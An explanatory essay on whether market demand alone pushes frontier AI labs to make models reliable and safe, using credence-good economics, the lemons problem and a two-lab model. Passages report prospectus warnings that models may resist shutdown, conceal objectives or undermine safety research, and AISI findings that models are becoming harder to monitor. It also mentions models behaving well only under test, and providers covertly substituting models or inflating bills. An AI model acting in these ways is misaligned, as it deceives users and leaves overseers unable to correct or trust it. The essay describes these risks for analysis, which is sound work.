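# Does Market Demand Alone Provide Enough Reliability and Safety in Frontier AI?

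## What would it mean for the market to supply too little safety?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. They write software, analyse documents and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A few companies develop them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These companies, known in the field as labs, sell access to their models to customers who want models that work. Whether that demand alone leads labs to make the models safe enough is a question about quality in markets, which economists have studied for decades in trades such as medicine and car repair. Much depends on how much of the quality customers can see and how much of the harm from poor quality affects other people.

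### Who sells to whom

Anthropic's accounts became public in October 2026, when the company filed to sell shares on the stock market. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company took in that amount in the first half of the year from metered use of its models and from subscriptions, and nothing from advertising. An amended filing a week later added the third quarter. Metered use brought in 79% of revenue over the nine months, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the investor-research firm Sacra. In the year to September, about 11,900 customers who had each spent at least $100,000 supplied 74% of revenue, and about 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest.

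Some of the large customers are enterprise buyers, organisations that use a model for their own work. The consulting firm Deloitte, for instance, has made Anthropic's model Claude available to more than 470,000 employees. Others are downstream firms, which build products on a lab's model and sell them, as Spellbook does with contract-review software. Many buy through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google or Microsoft rather than from the lab, so there can be several companies between a lab and the person who reads the model's answer.

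Consumers matter more to OpenAI, which got about 60% of its revenue from them at the start of 2026. By August, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, was telling shareholders that businesses now accounted for more than half, according to a CNBC story relayed in IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026). People on free plans aren't buyers, so they can leave but have no payment to withhold.

### The case for relying on demand

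Under metered billing, a lab earns money only while customers keep sending it work. A customer who finds that a model breaks working code can give the next job to a rival. The main argument for leaving safety to the market is that unreliable models do not sell, so profit already pushes labs toward safety. Economists have long studied this idea. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) examines how far the threat of losing repeat business can make sellers keep promises that no court enforces.

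A formula from Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, shows why a buyer would pay for consistency as well as for average performance. They write the risk-adjusted value of an AI investment as

RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is its standard deviation (how widely results scatter around the average) and λ is the buyer's dislike of risk. Suppose two models each save a company $100,000 a month on average. The erratic one has a standard deviation of $60,000 and the steady one $20,000. With λ at 0.5 the erratic model is worth $70,000 a month to the company and the steady one $90,000, so the company would pay up to $20,000 a month more for steadiness. Tomei and colleagues also argue that uncertainty about risk keeps many enterprises from adopting AI, and that some AI providers have offered unlimited indemnities, promises to cover a customer's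 losses, to keep up their sales.

Anthropic's recent revenue gives this view some support. Its quarterly revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and by 47% in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown largely to a period when buyers found Anthropic's models weaker than the competition. Other factors may have contributed. Anthropic estimated that price cuts alone had cost it about $600 million between the two quarters, and Mowshowitz mentions claims that demand dips in the summer anyway. Still, revenue seems to respond when a model disappoints its users. Those users were mostly judging how well the models did their work, so more evidence is needed to show that revenue also responds to safety.

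### Reliability, safety and alignment

Reliability is how consistently a model does what the buyer asked, across repeated tries and unusual cases. Safety means the model is unlikely to harm its buyer or outsiders, whether through error, misuse or the pursuit of unintended goals. Outsiders are people the model could harm who have no contract with the lab or the buyer.

Reliability and safety often go together. A coding agent that deletes a customer's database is both unreliable and unsafe, and the same repair fixes both problems. But a model that writes working malware every time a criminal asks for it is highly reliable and very unsafe. A model that refuses every request will hurt almost no one, but customers won't pay for it.

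Alignment means making a model's goals and behavior match what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. An aligned model can still fail because it lacks skill. A model that behaves well wherever its users look but pursues other goals elsewhere is more worrying, because its reliability record would be spotless. Sacra notes that Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that models may resist shutdown or conceal information.

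Nobody can yet certify any of these qualities the way engineers certify a bridge. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science written with guidance from more than 100 experts, that mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds. For AI, they write, computer scientists cannot give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour, or even that it will consistently get its tasks right.

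### How much safety is enough

Economists say a market underprovides safety when it supplies less than the efficient level, the point where one more unit of safety would cost society exactly as much as it is worth. This benchmark allows some risk, because each further reduction in risk tends to cost more than the last, and at some point the money would do more good elsewhere.

Imagine a lab deciding how many weeks to test a model before release. It will add a week as long as the extra revenue exceeds the extra cost, and stop when the two are equal. Society would want the testing to go on until the extra cost equals the whole extra benefit, whoever receives it. In symbols, let *s* be the amount of safety work, C(s) its cost, R(s) the revenue it brings the lab, B(s) its benefit to buyers and E(s) its benefit to outsiders. Writing a prime for the effect of one more unit, and assuming that returns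 diminish:

- the lab stops where R′(s) = C′(s)
- the efficient level is where B′(s) + E′(s) = C′(s)

At the point where the lab stops adding safety, one more unit of safety would create (B′ − R′) + E′ in value that the lab isn't paid for. B′ − R′ is the value to buyers that doesn't become revenue, mainly because buyers can't recognise it. E′ is the value to outsiders.

The sum can also be negative, in which case the market supplies too much safety. For example, a purchasing department might pay extra for a model that refuses anything slightly suspicious, because refusals look careful. The company might then lose more from blocked work than it gains in protection.

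The argument so far assumes that a lab spends on safety only what safety earns, but real labs may spend more. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's legal duty, as a public benefit corporation, to balance its stockholders' financial interests with those of people materially affected by its conduct. Mowshowitz thinks the filing understates how much the company would give up for safety. But this extra spending comes from a charter or the founders' convictions, and a lab with neither would have no reason to match it.

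### Quality that buyers cannot see

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson sorted goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. A buyer can judge a search good before paying, but has to use an experience good to judge it. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an example of an experience good. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality a buyer cannot judge even after using them, or can judge only at great cost. Their typical example was repairs. A driver whose car starts again knows that the fault is gone, but has to trust the mechanic about whether the car needed the new part, or even whether the mechanic fitted one.

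When the seller knows more about quality than the buyer, which economists call an information asymmetry, quality can end up too low or too high. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006), a survey of the field, separates undertreatment, where the customer needs an elaborate repair and gets a simple one, from overtreatment, where a car that needed an adjustment gets a new engine. It cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors' families may be healthier for other reasons, but one would expect this pattern if surgeons operate less freely on people who can question them. Markets do not always fail in this way. In the paper's model, sellers behave honestly under a handful of conditions, one of which is that customers can verify what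 they received or that the law protects them from inadequate treatment.

The term has a second use that fits AI better. Unlike a driver who does not know what repairs a car needs, a shopper who buys organic eggs knows what she wants but cannot tell whether she got it. A law firm that wants a model that will never leak a client's files has the same problem, because a year without a known leak doesn't show that the model is secure. Safety work that customers can't see costs the lab money and may earn it nothing, so the lab is more likely to do too little of it than too much.

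### Harm to outsiders

An externality is a cost or benefit, such as the harm from factory smoke, that falls on outsiders and so is not included in the price. Bengio and colleagues apply the idea to AI. They write that private companies have less reason to invest in preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many of the potential harms from AI fall on third parties. Their example is a system that lets someone make sexual images of a real person without consent. The victim bears the psychological and social harm, which is not included in the cost of developing the product. They add that competition may penalise cautious firms, and that it remains unclear how well existing liability law, the duty to pay for harm one has caused, suits AI. They explain why we should expect the market to underinvest in safety, but do not estimate by how much. They treat information asymmetry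 as a separate problem, by which they mainly mean that labs know things policymakers do not. Buyers often lack this information too.

Some externalities come from buyers who want less safety, such as fraudsters. A lab that cuts off a fraudster gives up revenue to protect people who pay it nothing. Sacra reports that Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms accounted for 5–7% of its revenue over the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Not all of those customers were dangerous, since a breach of commercial terms may hurt only Anthropic.

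The business scholar Bhaskar Chakravorti finds the same asymmetry in the prospectus, which devotes 69,800 words to risk, nearly all of it risk to Anthropic (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). The prospectus treats catastrophe and job losses as possible costs to the company, but doesn't count the harm its products might do to everyone else. A prospectus exists to inform investors, so the omission doesn't suggest that Anthropic is unusually callous, but it does show which costs a company has to count when it raises money. The extreme case is what Anthropic describes to investors as "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a phrase quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. No company could pay for harm on that scale, so even under a strict duty to compensate, most of the cost would fall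 on others.

### A worked example

Suppose a safety improvement would cost a lab $3 million and save buyers $5 million and outsiders $10 million, a net gain to society of $12 million. But buyers can recognise only 40% of their own saving, so they will pay at most $2 million, and the lab leaves the improvement out.

If the same buyers had full information, they would pay up to $5 million, the lab would go ahead, and outsiders would receive their $10 million in benefits without paying anything. The strongest argument for the market is that when the same work protects both buyers and outsiders, informed buyers will fund protection for everyone.

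If the improvement costs $8 million, even fully informed buyers won't cover the cost, because the improvement is worth only $5 million to them. The lab would lose $3 million by making it, even though society would gain $7 million.

| Cost to the lab | Made if buyers recognise 40% of their saving? | Made if buyers recognise all of it? | Net gain to society if made |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Yes | Yes | $14 million |
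| $3 million | No | Yes | $12 million |
| $8 million | No | No | $7 million |
| $16 million | No | No | −$1 million |

If the improvement costs between $2 million and $5 million, the obstacle is that buyers lack information, which a trustworthy test or audit could provide. If it costs between $5 million and $15 million, the obstacle is the externality, and self-interested buyers won't pay for the improvement however well it is tested. If it costs more than $15 million, the lab is right to leave it out, even though people will suffer harm that it could have prevented.

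The example makes the market look slightly better than it is, because it lets the lab collect every dollar that buyers are willing to pay, which a lab with rivals seldom can. It also assumes that buyers give no weight to outsiders' losses, which the law can change. If buyers had to compensate outsiders for $4 million of the $10 million, fully informed buyers would offer up to $9 million and the $8 million improvement would go ahead. Buyers who still recognised only 40% of what they stood to save would offer $3.6 million, too little to fund it.

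## Which qualities of an AI model can a buyer check?

In the worked example, poorly informed buyers could recognise 40% of what a safety improvement was worth to them. In practice, the share differs between qualities, from close to 100% for speed to close to zero for the absence of hidden goals.

### From price lists to hidden goals

Before buying, a buyer can time a few responses and look up the price per token, the word fragment labs bill by. In *AI as a Credence Good*, a theoretical paper on competition between AI providers, Zhang, Li and Bao (2026) treat price, speed and interface as usually observable to users. They argue that users often cannot observe reliability well, even after using a model. For instance, an answer may contain invented citations, and a program may break only in unusual cases.

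Buyers learn about other qualities by using the model. After a month, a company knows how often the service went down. A programmer who runs automatic tests after every change learns within minutes whether the model's code passes. But tests cover only what somebody thought to test, so code that passes them all may still contain a security hole that nobody finds for a year.

| Quality | How a buyer could learn it | Kind of good |
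|---|---|---|
| Price per token, speed | Price list and a short trial | Search |
| Uptime | A few weeks of use | Experience |
| Success on tasks with automatic tests | Running the tests on the buyer's own work | Experience |
| Subtle errors in expert advice | Paying another expert, or waiting for the consequences | Mostly credence |
| Failures rarer than 1 in 10,000 | Tens of thousands of checked trials | Credence for most buyers |
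| Hidden goals | No dependable method yet | Credence |

The same model can fall into different rows for different buyers. A senior lawyer may see at once that a model has misread a clause, while a small shop owner would not. But checking takes time even for the lawyer. If a model drafts a memo for 50 cents and checking it takes $100 of a lawyer's time, a firm that checks every memo gives up much of what it hoped to save. If it checks only one in twenty, it will get a fair idea of the error rate, but most of the errors will go out to clients.

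### Why rare failures are hard to see

Suppose a model fails on each task with probability *p*, and one failure doesn't make another more likely. The chance of getting *n* clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A buyer who has seen no failures can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would have made such a clean run less than 5% likely. The highest rate that survives is the one where

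(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

A model that completes 100 tasks without a failure could still have a true failure rate of 3%, by what statisticians call the rule of three. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tasks without a failure. A firm that gives a model 100 tasks every working day would need about 14 months to run that many. If the lab replaces the model in the meantime, the firm has to start again, because the new model may fail at a different rate and on different tasks.

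Choosing between two models is harder still. If one fails once in 10,000 tasks and the other twice, a buyer who runs 30,000 tasks on each will see three failures from the first and six from the second, on average. But the counts vary by chance, and in about one such test in five the worse model will fail no more often than the better one.

The rule also assumes that the buyer notices every failure. If the buyer notices only a fraction *d* of them, the upper limit on the failure rate becomes 3/(n · d). A buyer who catches one failure in ten needs 300,000 tasks with no noticed failures to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, and a buyer who catches none learns nothing about the rate, however many tasks it runs. Large organisations can easily run many tasks. If each of the 470,000 Deloitte employees with access to Claude used it once in a day, the firm would have far more than the 30,000 trials needed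 when every failure is noticed, but it would still have to work out which answers were wrong.

The limit also doesn't apply to tasks unlike the ones the buyer tried. An attacker searches for prompts that make the model misbehave, so a long clean record on ordinary office work is weak evidence of security. Hidden goals are even harder to check, because a model that recognises tests could behave well in all of them.

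### Do people notice bad advice?

In *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good*, Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022) ran an online experiment to test whether people can judge an algorithm by using it. The 1,263 participants each looked at 16 pictures of 942 to 3,084 dots, too many to count in the 60 seconds allowed. For each picture, they guessed the number of dots, saw an algorithm's estimate and then guessed again. They earned up to 15 cents per guess, depending on its accuracy.

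The algorithm estimated the number of dots in a picture by counting those in three small areas and scaling up. Its estimates were always too low because it sampled only from the edges, and the dots were densest in the middle. One group got no help in judging the algorithm. Other groups saw how it worked, learned the right answer after each round, or both.

The 324 participants without help never learned to keep their distance from the algorithm. On average, their second guesses were closer to its estimate than their first guesses in all 16 rounds. A few wrote afterwards that the numbers had seemed too low, but another participant thought they were too high. The revised version of the study, *Advised by an Algorithm* (2025), gives the average errors on a logarithmic scale, which convert into these typical misses:

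| Help given | Participants | Final guess typically wrong by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| None | 324 | 2.5 |
| Explanation of the algorithm | 314 | 3.5 |
| Right answer after each round | 312 | 1.6 |
| Both | 313 | 2.2 |

Learning the right answers helped. The explanation led people to trust the algorithm less but gave them no better number, and some entered absurdly low guesses. The harm from the explanation is much smaller when guesses below 100 are excluded, so Biermann and colleagues conclude only that it did not help. The group that got both the right answers and the explanation did slightly better than the group without help, but the difference could be due to chance.

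This is weaker evidence for the credence-good view than the original title suggests. In 14 of the 16 rounds, the biased algorithm was closer to the truth than the unaided group's first guesses were on average, so following it was fairly sensible. Participants' mistake was failing to guess higher than the algorithm did. The revised paper moves the credence-good argument to an appendix and warns that the result depends heavily on the task. Guessing the number of dots is also a very different task from reading a contract.

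The finding about feedback seems more useful. A further group of 302 people got both kinds of help, with pictures that suited the algorithm alternating with pictures that did not. They followed the algorithm more closely when it was accurate. People can apparently learn where an algorithm is reliable if somebody keeps telling them the right answers. Automatic tests give programmers this feedback, but a patient who asks a model about a symptom may never find out whether the answer was right.

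The amount people pay for advice may not reflect its quality either. In *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice*, Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026) sold participants stock-price forecasts from algorithms, financial experts and peers. Participants offered the most for the algorithmic forecasts, which were no more accurate than the others.

### When a market works without checking

Many garages do honest work for customers who cannot check it, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer built a model to show when garages do this. A customer knows that the car has a fault but not whether it is minor or major. A cheap repair fixes only minor faults, and an expensive one fixes both. In three of the four combinations of fault and repair, the car works afterward and the customer is satisfied. The customer can tell that the garage chose the wrong repair only when a cheap repair fails to fix a major fault.

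The model has four assumptions:

- **Liability:** the garage cannot do the cheap repair when the car needs the expensive one.
- **Verifiability:** the garage cannot do the cheap repair and charge for the expensive one.
- **Commitment:** once the garage has examined the car, the customer has the repair done there.
- **Homogeneity:** all customers are equally likely to have a major fault and value a working car equally.

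If commitment and homogeneity hold, either liability or verifiability is enough for the market to give every customer honest service. With verifiability, customers can tell from the prices whether a garage has a reason to lie. Suppose the cheap repair costs the garage $100 and the expensive one $600. A garage that charges $150 and $900 earns $50 on one and $300 on the other, so it will say every car has a major fault. Customers prefer a garage that charges $150 and $650, because it earns $50 either way. With liability alone, the garage charges one flat price and does the cheapest repair that works. With neither, it always does the cheap repair and bills for the expensive one, and customers who expect this may stop coming.

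The nearest AI equivalent is a service that decides for each request whether a small or large model will answer, or how long the model will reason before answering. Some of the assumptions fit such a service better than others.

Liability requires a failure that the buyer can notice and prove. Code that fails a test qualifies, but slightly wrong tax advice that sounds plausible usually doesn't. Buyers on metered billing also pay for wrong answers, unless the contract says otherwise.

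A buyer making a single request isn't committed to one lab, since sending the same question to two costs only a few cents. In the economic model, this matters mainly when liability holds but verifiability does not. A flat price then makes customers with minor faults subsidise the rest, and a rival can attract those customers by selling only cheap repairs. The waste comes from paying for several diagnoses, which costs little with AI. A second opinion can also help the buyer, although two AI models may make the same mistake. A company that has built its product around one AI model is closer to being committed.

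The assumption that customers are alike fails for AI, because a lab's customers range from students to banks. When customers differ in the economic model, a monopolist that can offer several price schemes gives some of them an honest diagnosis and sells others the expensive repair without a diagnosis. Competition between labs should limit this.

The pricing argument also requires customers to know what each repair costs the seller, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer call a very strong assumption. AI buyers rarely know what it costs a lab to answer a request, so they can't tell from a price list which answer the lab would rather give. They must therefore rely on verifiability, which depends on whether they can tell what they received.

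### Which model answered, and how many tokens?

Most business customers reach a model through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests and get text back. A provider could answer some of those requests with a cheaper model and bill for the expensive one. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested ways to detect this in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* They trained classifiers to distinguish the output of several models from that of quantized copies, which store the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. The classifiers were right between 49% and 52% of the time, no better than guessing, although a similar method had earlier told entirely different models apart about 98% of the time.

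Asking a model what it is doesn't work either. The models that Cai and colleagues questioned at best named their model family, and a hidden instruction often made them claim to be something else. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

*API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a newer audit method that catches more substitutions. The auditor runs a genuine copy of the model and measures how likely that copy would be to give the provider's answers. Honest providers use different settings, which tend to shift these likelihoods together, so the audit corrects for the common shift and then counts the answers that are still unusually unlikely. In 13 of 16 simulated cases where a provider used another model for 10% of its answers, the audit caught the substitution at least 69% of the time with 200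 requests, which cost less than 16 cents in API charges. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 real services that the study treated as honest. But in one case, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the audit never caught the substitution, even with 400 requests.

The auditor needs a copy of the model, so the method works only if the model's weights (the numbers that define it) are available. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) likewise presents a test for providers that serve open-weight models. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models private, so their customers cannot run such an audit themselves.

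The bill is hard to check too. Many models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and providers often charge for this text without showing it. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied three schemes for auditing token counts and found that a dishonest provider could overstate hidden reasoning by 1,469% on average without detection. An honest bill of $100 would become about $1,569. The schemes fail because the auditor can only check whether the provider's own reports agree.

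Showing users the model's reasoning makes overcharging harder but doesn't prevent it. The same text can be split into tokens in more than one way, so a provider can report one long token as two short ones and charge for both. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) describes a simple way to split tokens without raising suspicion, as long as the provider doesn't split too many. Hoque and colleagues found that a provider could overcharge by about 51% even when users could read everything the model wrote.

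These studies measure what a provider could do undetected, but they don't show that any lab cheats. Some also propose remedies. *CoIn* (2025) describes a system that lets a trusted third party check fingerprints of the hidden tokens, and it caught up to 94.7% of inflated counts. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes signed receipts that tie each charge to a particular request and model. In tests on five models, the receipts and their checks added 54–66 milliseconds of processing per request. This delay looks small, but a customer cannot introduce such a system without the provider's cooperation.

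Better receipts may also achieve less than the theory predicts. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter had 936 participants play buyers and sellers in a laboratory credence-goods market. Liability made the market much more efficient, while verifiability had only a minor effect. Even with a receipt proving that the large model answered, a buyer would not know whether the answer was right.

Quality can also drop by accident. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that three infrastructure faults had degraded some of Claude's answers during the previous weeks. Some users had noticed the problem and complained, but the company's own evaluations had not detected it.

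### When the lab doesn't know either

Theories of hidden quality usually assume that the seller knows how good the product is. An economics blog post, *Information asymmetry, adverse selection, and large language models* (2024), makes the same assumption about AI, that firms know whether their model is good and users don't. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's economic model, a garage always diagnoses the fault correctly. They mention that real experts differ in skill and effort, but don't model those differences.

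The assumption is reasonable for many qualities. A lab handles far more requests than any one customer, so its *n* is much larger, and it knows which tests it ran and which ones went badly. It has less of an advantage in *d*, the share of failures that somebody notices. A hospital may find out months later that a model's advice was wrong, and the lab may never hear of it. If the model is hiding something, the lab may be no more able than its customers to detect it.

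According to Nolan, Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are may decline as a result. The models also do a growing share of the company's research, including its safety research, and Anthropic warns that a misaligned model could undermine that work. Companies tend to list everything that might go wrong in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings alone don't show that Anthropic's ability to measure alignment is already declining.

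Better evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracks the properties that allow a monitor, often another AI model, to catch a model doing something undesirable. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read. They have also become better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when asked to. Monitoring still catches a good deal, but it is uncertain how much it misses. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the limits of many techniques as poorly understood.

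Information asymmetry, where the lab knows something the buyer doesn't, is a different problem from ignorance they share. Suppose a leak would cost a law firm $10 million, and one model has a 1% chance of causing a leak each year while another has a 3% chance. The safer model saves the firm an expected $200,000 a year. If the lab selling it knows both figures, it could charge up to that much more by proving them. The only obstacle is that the firm has no reason to take the lab's word for it, which an outside audit might solve.

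If the lab doesn't know how likely a leak is, it can publish every test it has run and the firm still won't know which model to buy. An auditor with the same tools couldn't measure the risk any better. The lab could promise to pay for any leak, but it would have to guess how much that might cost, and the firm would be insured without learning which model was safer. Someone first has to invent a better way to measure the risk, and the lab will pay for that only if it expects to earn the money back or avoid a loss.

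The two problems also call for different rules. Requiring labs to disclose test results helps when a lab already has results that buyers lack. When nobody has the results, this requirement may discourage a lab from running a test that could go badly. Making labs pay for harm gives them a reason to run the test, if someone can trace the harm to the model.

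## What happens to quality when buyers cannot tell good models from bad?

A buyer who can't tell a good product from a bad one will offer the same price for both. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) analyzes how this affects sellers of good products, with used cars as its example. "Lemon" is American slang for a bad car.

### Akerlof's market for lemons

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), written for the year Akerlof shared the Nobel prize in economics, gives a simple version of the argument. Suppose 100 people each have a car they might sell. Half the cars are good, half are lemons, and only the owners know which are which.

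| | Worth to its owner | Worth to a buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Good car | $8,000 | $10,000 |
| Lemon | $3,000 | $4,000 |

If buyers could see quality, all 100 cars would sell, because every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. But buyers can't see it, so all cars sell at one price. With an even chance of getting a good car, a buyer will pay at most the average, $7,000. The owners of good cars would rather keep them than sell at that price. Buyers can work this out, so they expect only lemons and pay no more than $4,000. The 50 good cars go unsold, and the $2,000 in value that each sale would have created is lost.

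Economists call this adverse selection. The price attracts mainly the sellers buyers want to avoid. This doesn't happen in every market with hidden quality. If only a quarter of the cars were lemons, the average car would be worth $8,500 to a buyer and the good ones would sell. In this example, good cars leave the market once lemons make up more than a third of the cars.

With many grades of quality, trade can stop altogether. In Akerlof's example, the cars range evenly from worthless to excellent, and each is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner. At a price of $10,000, owners offer only the cars they value at less than $10,000. These are worth $5,000 on average to their owners and $7,500 to buyers, so nobody buys. If the price falls to $7,500, owners withdraw the better of these cars, and the rest are worth an average of $5,625 to buyers. At every price, the cars on offer are worth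 less to buyers, on average, than they would have to pay, so no cars are sold.

Akerlof further concluded that dishonest sellers harm society beyond the money they take from their customers, because they also drive out honest trade. He also concluded that when buyers judge a product by the average quality on the market, most of the reward for one seller's improvements goes to the other sellers.

### How AI differs from used cars

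In Akerlof's used-car market, a car is good or bad before its owner decides whether to sell it, and owners of good cars hold them back. An AI lab chooses how much to spend on making a model reliable, so a good model may never be built, and no one can identify it as missing. Buyers of bad cars also soon discover the defects, while buyers of AI models may never learn which answers were wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat hidden quality in AI as an investment problem rather than a new case of Akerlof's lemons problem.

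The closest match to Akerlof's market is the trade in open-weight models, where many companies host the same model and sell access to it under the same name. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 services that sold gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Their accuracy on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, ranged from 41.5% to 51%. The six services that stored the model's numbers less precisely scored, on average, nine points lower than the other 13.

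Gao and colleagues present their method as a way to detect undisclosed changes, but the less accurate services they list had names containing words like "Turbo", "Fast" or "FP8" (a compact number format). The sellers had thus disclosed the changes, though only in terms that some buyers understood. Those buyers could avoid the less accurate versions, while others would think "Turbo" just meant faster.

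### A market with two labs

Zhang and colleagues built an economic model of this situation. Two labs sell to the same users, and each lab chooses between a basic AI model and a reliable one. The reliable model makes fewer errors, which is worth *v* to each user, but it is slower, which lowers its value to each user by ℓ. It costs the lab *c* more per user to run, and a fixed amount F to develop.

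A lab with the reliable model can pay for certification, such as an audit or standard test results. The certification is always truthful, but only a share λ of users can understand it. (This λ has nothing to do with the dislike of risk in the earlier formula.) Buying an amount *x* of certification costs kx²/2, and raises the share who understand from λ₀ to λ₀ + ρx. The other users give the reliable model no credit for making fewer errors, though they do notice that it is slow. On average, users therefore think it is better by

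Δ = λv − ℓ

Users also have habits, and many have software that already works with one lab's product. The economic model represents this by putting the labs at opposite ends of a line and spreading the users evenly between them. A user at distance *z* from a lab gets *tz* less value from its product, so a high *t* means users are reluctant to switch. The labs choose quality, then the amount of certification, and then prices.

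Suppose one lab sells the reliable model at price p_H and the other sells the basic model at p_L. The reliable lab's share of users is

s = 1/2 + (Δ − p_H + p_L)/(2t)

Each lab sets the price that earns it the most, given the other's price. Solving for both prices together gives

- p_H = t + (Δ + 2c)/3
- p_L = t + (c − Δ)/3

At these prices the reliable lab serves a share (3t + Δ − c)/(6t) of users and earns (3t + Δ − c)/3 on each, after running costs. Multiplying the two and subtracting the costs of development and certification gives its profit:

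(3t + Δ − c)²/(18t) − F − kx²/2

If both labs sell the basic model, they split the market and earn t/2 each. With no spending on certification, a lab that switches to the reliable model while its rival stays basic therefore gains

(Δ − c)/3 + (Δ − c)²/(18t) − F

The second term is usually small. The lab keeps only about a third of the advantage that users see, net of the extra running cost *c*, because its rival cuts prices in response. If users see an advantage smaller than *c*, the lab loses money even when development is free. The lab avoids this loss only if λ is greater than (ℓ + c)/v.

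### The model in numbers

Let t = 1, v = 1.2, ℓ = 0.1 and c = 0.3. These values are invented, since nobody has measured them for real labs. With them, the reliable model creates a net gain of 1.2 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.8 for each user it serves, whether or not the user understands why. But a lab will consider developing the model only if more than a third of users understand the evidence.

| Share of users who understand (λ) | 25% | 90% | 100% |
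|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage that users see (Δ) | 0.20 | 0.98 | 1.10 |
| Price of the reliable model | 1.27 | 1.53 | 1.57 |
| Price of the basic model | 1.03 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Reliable lab's share of users | 48% | 61% | 63% |
| Reliable lab's profit before F | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Highest F the lab would pay | None | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Highest F worth paying for society | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.49 |

When 25% of users understand, the reliable model earns 0.47 before development costs, so the lab stays with the basic model, which earns 0.50. When 90% understand, the reliable model earns 0.75, and the lab will develop it if the development cost, F, is below about 0.25.

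If F is also below about 0.20, the other lab will improve its model too. Each lab then earns 0.50 − F, less than if neither had improved its model, and users get all of the net gain apart from development costs, as defenders of the market hope.

Certification can help, but the lab has to pay for it. Suppose that 25% of users understand at the start, with ρ = 0.5 and k = 1. The most profitable amount of certification raises that share to 35% and leaves the lab with a profit of 0.49 before the development cost F, which is less than the 0.50 it earns without the reliable model. If certification costs half as much, the lab buys enough to raise the share to 46% and earns 0.508 before F. It would then develop the reliable model only if F were below 0.008, so almost any real development cost would deter it.

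### The quality trap

Zhang and colleagues use the term "quality trap" for cases where both labs sell the basic model even though society would be better off if one of them sold the reliable one. With no certification spending, society's gain from one reliable lab is

s(v − ℓ − c) − F − t(s − 1/2)²

The last term is a small loss because some users end up with the lab that suits them less. In the example with λ at 25%, the gain is positive for any F up to 0.39, but no lab would develop the reliable model even if development cost nothing. With λ at 90%, the trap covers values of F between 0.25 and 0.48.

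Users' limited understanding, which Zhang and colleagues blame for the trap, explains only part of it in this example. Even if every user understood the evidence, no lab would develop a reliable model that cost between 0.30 and 0.49, because price competition would pass too much of the benefit to users. Better information would lead labs to make the cheaper improvements, but not the most expensive ones that are still worth making.

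The economic model simplifies the market to two labs that each sell one AI model, only once. Real labs sell several models, so a lab could offer a reliable one to buyers who understand the difference and a cheap one to everyone else. Buyers also come back, which gives a lab a reason to protect its reputation. Zhang and colleagues reply that repeat purchases teach users little if they can't recognise errors. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) models competing AI services that deal with customers indefinitely and choose how carefully to verify their answers. In that model, the quality on offer depends partly on how many customers have a lot to lose from a mistake.

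Some users who don't understand the evidence may give too much credit for reliability, so it is also questionable to assume that they give none. In the stock-forecasting study by Hanaki and colleagues, participants kept overpaying for advice even after repeated and detailed feedback on whether it had been worth the price. A lab could charge overconfident buyers a high price for reliability whether or not it had done the work to provide it.

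The economic model also leaves out harm to outsiders, and including it would make the trap larger. The paper uses the model mainly to compare certification, minimum standards and liability as remedies.

### Choosing among good and bad AI systems

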